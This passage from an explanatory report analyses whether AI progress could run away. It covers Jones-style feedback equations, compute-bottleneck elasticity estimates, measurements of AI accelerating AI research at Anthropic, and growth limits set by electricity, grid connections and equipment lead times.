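today's computing power, without reversible computers or anything in space. If software also improved by the five orders of magnitude that would make it as efficient as human learning, the total would be 40 billion times.

The limits are much stronger evidence against infinite growth than against very large growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power and on the energy needed to erase information to identify conditions under which AI capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date. But few forecasts of runaway progress require infinity, and a 400,000-fold increase would be enormous. The only nearby limit is on ordinary chips, and people could still make more of them or write better software for them. How fast AI could approach the physical limits depends more on research, factories and power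 stations than on the laws of physics.

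## What has to be true for AI progress to run away?

Physics leaves room for AI to improve enormously. How quickly it could improve depends on whether it can speed up its own development. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts with an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", as Good puts it in a passage Ord quotes. Good thought an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

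That conclusion needs another premise, because a better designer makes faster progress only if designs do not become harder to improve at the same time. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### The feedback equation

Recent models of this return mostly build on an equation for invention that Charles Jones published in 1995:

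dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research work and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is above zero, which means that ideas get harder to find, so if R stays the same, the growth rate of A falls as A rises.

The main evidence for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. They found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the 2020 paper found the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity across many industries, products and firms.

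Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, C, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R = C × A. The growth rate of A becomes

δC^λ A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growing AI workforce then outweighs the growing difficulty. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

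Falling research productivity therefore does not rule out acceleration. The research effort needed to double the number of components on a chip rose 18-fold, while the number of components rose more than a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of researchers could have grown much faster than the need for them.

Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence, because it adds researchers without making them cleverer. He considers it a kind of lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

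### An example with and without a ceiling

Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.2 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes about 13% less time than the one before it, because 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87.

| Doublings | Total improvement | Months if every doubling takes six | Months if each takes 13% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 30 | 23 |
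| 10 | 1,024 times | 60 | 35 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 120 | 43 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 46 |

The last row describes an impossible outcome. Suppose instead that AI can improve at most 1,000-fold, and that its growth slows as it approaches this ceiling, as in a logistic curve, with the growth rate multiplied by (1 − A/1,000). AI then never reaches infinity, but it still gets halfway to the ceiling in about 35 months, compared with about 60 months under the same ceiling without acceleration.

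The ceiling ends the acceleration early. The growth rate rises from about 11% to 25% a month, then begins to fall after about 30 months, when AI has reached only a sixth of the maximum. But by then AI is already 167 times better than at the start.

### How long does one generation take?

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI companies train one model after another, which can change whether A ever reaches infinity. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If it instead gains A² at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date.

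Ord calls growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date "singular", and proves that in a stepwise model it has two requirements:

- **The generation times must add up to a finite total.** Generation time, the length of one trip around the feedback loop, has to approach zero quickly enough.
- **The improvements must add up to an infinite total.** Each one can be small, and they can even shrink.

Singular growth, meaning infinite progress in finite time, requires both that generations shorten fast enough and that improvements are large enough. More of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so singular growth is impossible however large the improvements are. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years,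 and an improvement of only 1/n per generation is enough for singular growth.

A simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both requirements. If chip speeds double after two years, and the researchers are programs running on those chips, the researchers then work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the speed reaches infinity after four years. The model works only if people or machines can design, manufacture and install new chips in almost no time.

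Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and developing a better method for the main stage of training an AI model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold contributes only a small part of a system's research ability, so the gains from rewriting it would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

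In the example above, suppose that each generation doubles A and takes at least two months. Acceleration stops after eight generations, in month 31, and from then on AI improves 64-fold every year. The two-month minimum prevents A from reaching infinity in month 46, as it would under the equation alone, but by then AI is already about 33,000 times better than at the start.

Ord therefore considers growth that is faster than exponential but never singular to be the default outcome of a strong feedback loop. He describes a plausible course for an explosion:

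1. Progress is exponential at the speed of human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and progress is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

A finite world guarantees the fourth stage. People who worry about runaway progress are mostly worried about the second and third.

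### More AI researchers or more capable ones?

The feedback equation measures all research in the same unit, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

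Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, with a baseline value of 0.61.

If L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour in researcher-equivalents and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, total research capacity can never exceed either

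L + X or L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The first limit applies because AI cannot do more work than its chips allow. The second applies because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With 1,000 human researchers, Tadepalli's model gives the following capacities, in researcher-equivalents:

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 68,000 |
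| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, increasing its labour from 10,000 researchers to infinitely many adds little. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which some tasks become much faster but the others limit overall progress. But if AI labour stays at 10,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do beyond 90% doesn't help much either, because the same labour has to cover more tasks.

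An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough:

g_E / g_R > 1 and g_H / [(1 − σ)g_R] > 1,

where g_R is the growth rate of research input, g_E that of efficiency, and g_H the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. AI never has to take over the last task for this to happen, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly.

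Tadepalli estimated both ratios from recent data. The efficiency ratio was 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. For the capability ratio, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks they are based on, and calculated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gave a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI became capable enough but its efficiency improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

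The capability result is probably less secure than it looks, because it assumes that research projects lasting months follow the same pattern as tasks lasting minutes or hours. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and it cannot represent an explosion caused by AI choosing what to research much better than any person could.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

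Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop directly. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. The strength of the loop is the product of three effects:

1. **Research effort improves software.** AI software had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also grown about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which gives this effect a value of 1.
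2. **Better software makes AI more capable.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5.
3. **More capable AI adds research effort.** This is the effect they know least about.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The third effect must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

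For an estimate of the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. That works out at ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

So the loop did not appear to be sustaining itself when they published the estimate in September 2026. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

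The conclusion could also change in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the current effect. That 9% is an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the last four points, which would be half of the total gain, the recent effect would be about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

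Such an acceleration could be brief. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no AI system can make it more than twice as fast. The acceleration could also be narrow, because AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

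### Has AI research already sped up?

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, each 1% of software progress leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. If a company kept adding staff and chips as before, its software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without help from AI. Progress would stay at that higher rate, and would slow down if the company stopped expanding.

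This makes reports of faster progress easy to misread. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which showed that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated, but published only the totals. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. By then, the company had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

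METR later investigated Anthropic and reached a more dramatic result. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, in a passage quoted by noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

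This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, and the comparison depends on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

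Even if METR's estimates are exactly right, they do not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which a loop with a strength of only 0.44 could eventually do. The actual loop could be stronger if its effects are still building up. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could have doubled, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a loop well below the threshold for runaway progress could also double the pace.

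The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated in September 2026 that it would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research at OpenAI, that each further improvement required much more money and computing power, and that progress had not yet accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree about the rising cost, according to noahpinion, but think progress has sped up.

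METR's findings contradict Naam's last point, at least for Anthropic. They are also hard to reconcile with his estimate. If his figures mean that the loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, AI should eventually speed up progress by only 11% to 25%, far less than METR found.

Naam's evidence about actual research work is harder to dismiss. In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable details, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the companies.

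METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version of the report.

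## Would a fixed supply of compute stop AI from accelerating its own improvement?

A software feedback loop needs no new chips, but it relies heavily on existing ones. AI companies use their research chips to run AI researchers, to run experiments (mostly training models to test ideas), and to train the final model with the ideas that worked. The feedback equation includes the extra AI researchers that more efficient software can run on those chips. It is less clear that such software also allows more useful experiments.

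A limit on compute is the most direct form of the resource argument because it applies to AI's improvement of itself, the process that is supposed to run away. A shortage of experiments could hold back research even in existing data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. They found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI systems as researchers.

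### What could unlimited researchers do with the same chips?

In the constant-elasticity function, let R now be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour of people and AI together, again with equal weights and a starting value of 1. If R stays fixed and the elasticity, σ, is below 1, yearly research output can never exceed

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
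|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

When the elasticity is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the maximum. Going from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the maximum 32-fold, though it makes little difference to the gain from the first hundredfold increase in labour.

The maximum applies to the speed of research, not to how good software can eventually become. Suppose software starts out improving at a rate of threefold a year, and each gain of the same absolute size takes the same amount of research. If research can become at most twice as fast, software becomes 10 times better in about four years and 1,000 times better in about 450. If research can become 32 times as fast, these improvements take three months and 28 years. Software can keep improving without limit in both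 cases. Fixed compute ends the acceleration, and progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find, but software could first become 10 times better in three months.

### What do AI companies' choices suggest?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They reasoned that when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee. The size of this shift gives the elasticity:

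ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. For example, if the price of compute halves relative to wages and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

They applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Most of the inputs were rough:

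- **Staff** numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from people in operations or product teams.
- **Wages** came from the accounts of DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and of OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **The price of compute** was the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using.
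- **Research compute** was the weakest input. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu assumed this ratio for every company in every year.

In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the two would be strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would not rule out a software explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

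Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, on the assumption that a company training larger models also has to test its ideas on larger models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more of these experiments.

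The two models give different results because the price of a single computing operation fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If companies needed operations, they were switching from staff to compute as compute became relatively cheaper, which is how people treat substitutes. If they needed frontier-sized experiments, they were spending more on them despite the rising price because staff could not replace them.

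Both results held up when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. Calculating the price of compute another way, however, lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar even though it falls below the crucial value of 1. Even then, the maximum research speed would be about 300 times today's, assuming equal weights.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a more serious problem. It means the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in one of the second model's two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI imply that research compute was nine times final training compute in 2024. The error would not matter if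 the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Why might the bottleneck be weaker than it looks?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues in detail against the compute bottleneck. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They argued that with the same elasticity in AI research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

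Davidson thinks this proves too much. An elasticity of 0.7 would mean that trillions of AI researchers, each far more intelligent than any person, could never make software progress more than about six times as fast as today. He considers any maximum below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide:

- Studies of other industries usually cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. A software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
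- Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years.
- The studies count additional workers but not more intelligent ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if all researchers were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

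These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they do not show that the true figure is higher. Davidson's view of the maximum speed comes from thinking through what abundant researchers could do and from talking to people in the field, not from measurements.

His figures also assume that compute and labour have equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, compute should have a weight of two-thirds, which lowers the maximum at an elasticity of 0.83 from 32 to about 8.

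Even an elasticity of exactly 1 may not be enough for runaway progress. With compute's share at two-thirds, adding 1% more AI labour raises research output by only about a third of 1%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this makes the feedback loop a third as strong as it would be if labour were the only input. Before this correction, their estimates for several fields of AI were mostly somewhat above the threshold for an explosion, though very uncertain. The correction puts all of them below it.

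### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

The correction assumes that the supply of experiments stays fixed. Davidson replies that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. By one measure used by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same chips can therefore run 700 times as many experiments with models of that quality. If such experiments meet researchers' needs, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers. The elasticity then hardly matters, because neither input is scarce relative to the other.

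Better software would not let researchers run more experiments if each one had to be close to the size of the largest model. If a company's research chips can train its best model three times a year, a more efficient algorithm lets it train a better model, but still only three times a year. The debate is therefore largely about whether research requires experiments that large.

Davidson argues from history that frontier-sized experiments cannot be essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a strong argument against an elasticity near zero, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from training larger models rather than finding new ideas.

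Experiments that need little compute also do not guarantee an explosion. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed improvement. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measured research effort by the number of tests, and found that doubling it eventually makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. For a program that did its own research, an explosion would require that doubling research effort more than double efficiency. The estimate is close enough to that threshold that the data do not rule out an explosion, and chess may be a poor guide to language models.

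### Can small experiments predict large ones?

If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the compute it would need for one full-sized test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in compute per test does not change whether an explosion is possible. Research speeds up once, then has the same bottleneck as before. To overcome that bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn from ever smaller tests.

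Small experiments have already misled researchers about one of the most important decisions in training, how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting relatively little of the budget into data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models.

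Anson Ho gives further examples in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A small test can therefore lead researchers to adopt a bad idea or give up on a good one.

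AI researchers could also save compute by choosing their experiments better, designing them more carefully and stopping the unpromising ones early. These savings could be large, but they have a limit. If one experiment in twenty produces something useful, a researcher who always knew which one to run would need a twentieth of the compute. After that, no further gain in judgment would help, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

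Davidson's broadest reply is that AI needs only one route around the bottleneck. Researchers might improve the tools and instructions around a model, or have AI systems generate better training data, even if new architectures still required large experiments. In the constant-elasticity function, the scarcest input holds back everything, whereas researchers can move to whichever kind of work needs the least compute. How much this helps depends on how far those other kinds of work can improve AI.

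### Do the largest gains depend on scale?

A fixed supply of compute could also slow software progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Some software improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result by the same factor at every model size, but others save more as models get larger. If most past gains came from the second kind, companies obtained them partly by buying more chips.

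In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main algorithmic improvements of recent years to measure their effect on training efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, all the improvements tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient in total, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, which almost all current language models use.

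They then compared the two architectures over a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
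| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale. Someone who kept training very small models, with about 10¹⁶ operations each, might have seen a gain of only about 20-fold over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute might substantially slow progress in algorithms.

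This makes a software explosion less likely, but progress would not necessarily stop at today's scale. If someone discovered another architecture as good as the Transformer was in its time, companies with many chips could immediately use its full advantage, missing only the additional gains from even larger models. Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, since people would otherwise have made more of them already, but he accepts that a large population of very capable AI researchers might do better.

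Gundlach and colleagues also warn that limited compute would make such discoveries harder to recognise, because they look modest in small models. Their own experiments suggest that recognising them may still be possible, since they could see the Transformer's growing advantage in training runs that used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a notable 2023 model. But they knew in advance which architecture to test.

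The study's main weakness is that its runs were small, and Ho notes that its conclusions about large models require extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data or later stages of training, and they concede that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more direct test, measuring how much models improve at several fixed compute budgets, but leaves it to future work.

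Ho thinks better data explain a large part of software progress. In one early case, developers trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This method still requires someone to train the larger model first. But capabilities recently kept improving for a year with little growth in training compute, which Ho attributes more to data than to scale. If better data can keep improving models of the same size, the training bottleneck is weaker than the history of architectures suggests.

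Scale may also matter less than that history suggests. While compute was growing several-fold a year, researchers had good reason to look for ideas that would improve the next, larger model. If the supply stopped growing, they would look harder for ideas that improve models of the current size, and might find more of them.

### How likely is an explosion on fixed chips?

Davidson and Ho emphasise opposite sides of the debate, but their forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of such rapid improvement at around 15%. Both forecasts are personal judgments. Tadepalli found an explosion in 49% of simulations, but that figure is not comparable because the model leaves out bottlenecks in both experiments and training.

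Five orders of magnitude is a demanding standard, equal to more than ten years of software progress at threefold a year, or five years at tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for the current rate. To fit this into one year, research would have to run at least 5 to 10 times as fast as today, and faster still to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A maximum speed-up of 6 would therefore almost rule it out, while a maximum of 32 might not. A hundredfold improvement within a year would fall short of Davidson's definition, but it would still compress two to four years of progress into one.

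### What experiment would settle the elasticity?

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its software. Random budgets would remove a serious problem with company data, which is that the companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers or the most promising ideas.

When AI agents do the research, a company can also vary the amount of labour. It could give many groups of agents the same task, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a certain level of performance, and vary the number of agents and the compute for experiments separately. With equal weights on labour and compute, and the same experimental compute, ten times as many agents would raise output 2.8-fold if the elasticity is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if it is 1, which would be hard to tell apart. A thousand times as many agents would raise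 output about 10-fold and 32-fold, respectively. The experiment would therefore need to vary the number of agents over a very wide range.

It would also have to test the winning ideas in much larger models, and to repeat the process with target models of different sizes. The repetition would show whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest model, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing ideas at full size takes enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

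## How fast can the supply of electricity, chips and materials grow?

The debate about software feedback assumes a fixed number of chips, but in practice companies keep buying more. They could be forced to stop if the world ran out of something that chips or power stations need, or they could be held up because suppliers take years to expand. Exhaustion gets worse with time, whereas a delay ends when the new factory or power line opens. The argument from finite resources is about exhaustion, but data centres in 2026 were held back mostly by delays.

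### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World demand in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres of all kinds used about 1.7% of it.

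The IEA's projection of data centre electricity demand in 2030 has hardly changed. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and 950 TWh a year later. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised it to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

These projections imply growth of 14% to 16% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith used a similar rate, 15%, to calculate how soon energy would run out, but they applied it to all electricity. A 15% rise in data centres' electricity use raises world demand by only about a quarter of 1%. The IEA expected total demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

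Data centres built for AI are growing faster than other data centres. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple by 2030, a marked slowdown to about 25% a year, partly because of equipment shortages. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a former reviewer of the agency's work, notes that the only significant change to the 2025 scenarios was to scale back the fastest one in the near term.

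Computing power would still grow much faster than electricity use. If the efficiency of AI chips kept doubling every 2.7 years, three times as much electricity would support about 11 times as much computing power by 2030, which is growth of roughly 60% a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had been growing 2.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 64 in five years. An electricity shortage on the scale the IEA expects would therefore slow the growth of computing power considerably but not come close to stopping it.

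### Why the largest sites cannot keep doubling

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the power needed by the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If it ran at full power all year, it would use

0.946 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 TWh.

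The world uses about 3,450 times as much electricity as a site of this size. If the site's use doubled every year, it would need all the world's present electricity in about twelve years, because 3,450 is a little less than 2¹².

| Years after September 2026 | Power of the largest site | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 GW | |
| 5 | 30 GW | a third of the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid |
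| 7 | 121 GW | the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2026 |
| 12 | 3,900 GW | more than the world's average electricity use in 2025 |

The trend has to slow before 2038, and probably long before, since nobody is likely to put 121 gigawatts in one place. This finite-resource argument is sound, but it applies only to the size of the largest site. Companies can still increase their total computing by linking several sites or getting more computing from each watt.

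The capacity of large AI data centres is growing even faster, and that pace can last for even less time. The IEA tracks 93 of these data centres, and their combined capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to reach 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Growth at the same rate would bring it to 1,700 gigawatts by 2030, about half of the world's average electricity use. The agency expects far slower growth, with the capacity of all data centres rising from 120 to 240 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

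### Waiting for the grid

Generating enough electricity is the easier part. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, up from 5,000 in the previous ten. Much of that will be solar and wind power, which runs well below full capacity on average, but the added supply would still be far more than data centres need.

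The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular site by a particular date. Infobae cites the IEA's estimate that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power stations, storage and large electricity users are waiting for a grid connection. In the Netherlands the wait can average ten years, according to Latitude Media, and Dublin's grid operator has paused agreements with new data centres until 2028.

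Some of the waiting is for equipment. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. Large ones are built to order, and the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* puts the wait at up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. In the table below, the waits for cables come from the same page, the figure for transmission lines from the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, and those for turbines and memory from *The IEA Weighs in*.

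| Item | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Gas turbine | 5 years |
| Large transformer | up to 4 years |
| Ordinary power cable | 2 to 3 years |
| Direct-current cable for long distances | more than 5 years |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |

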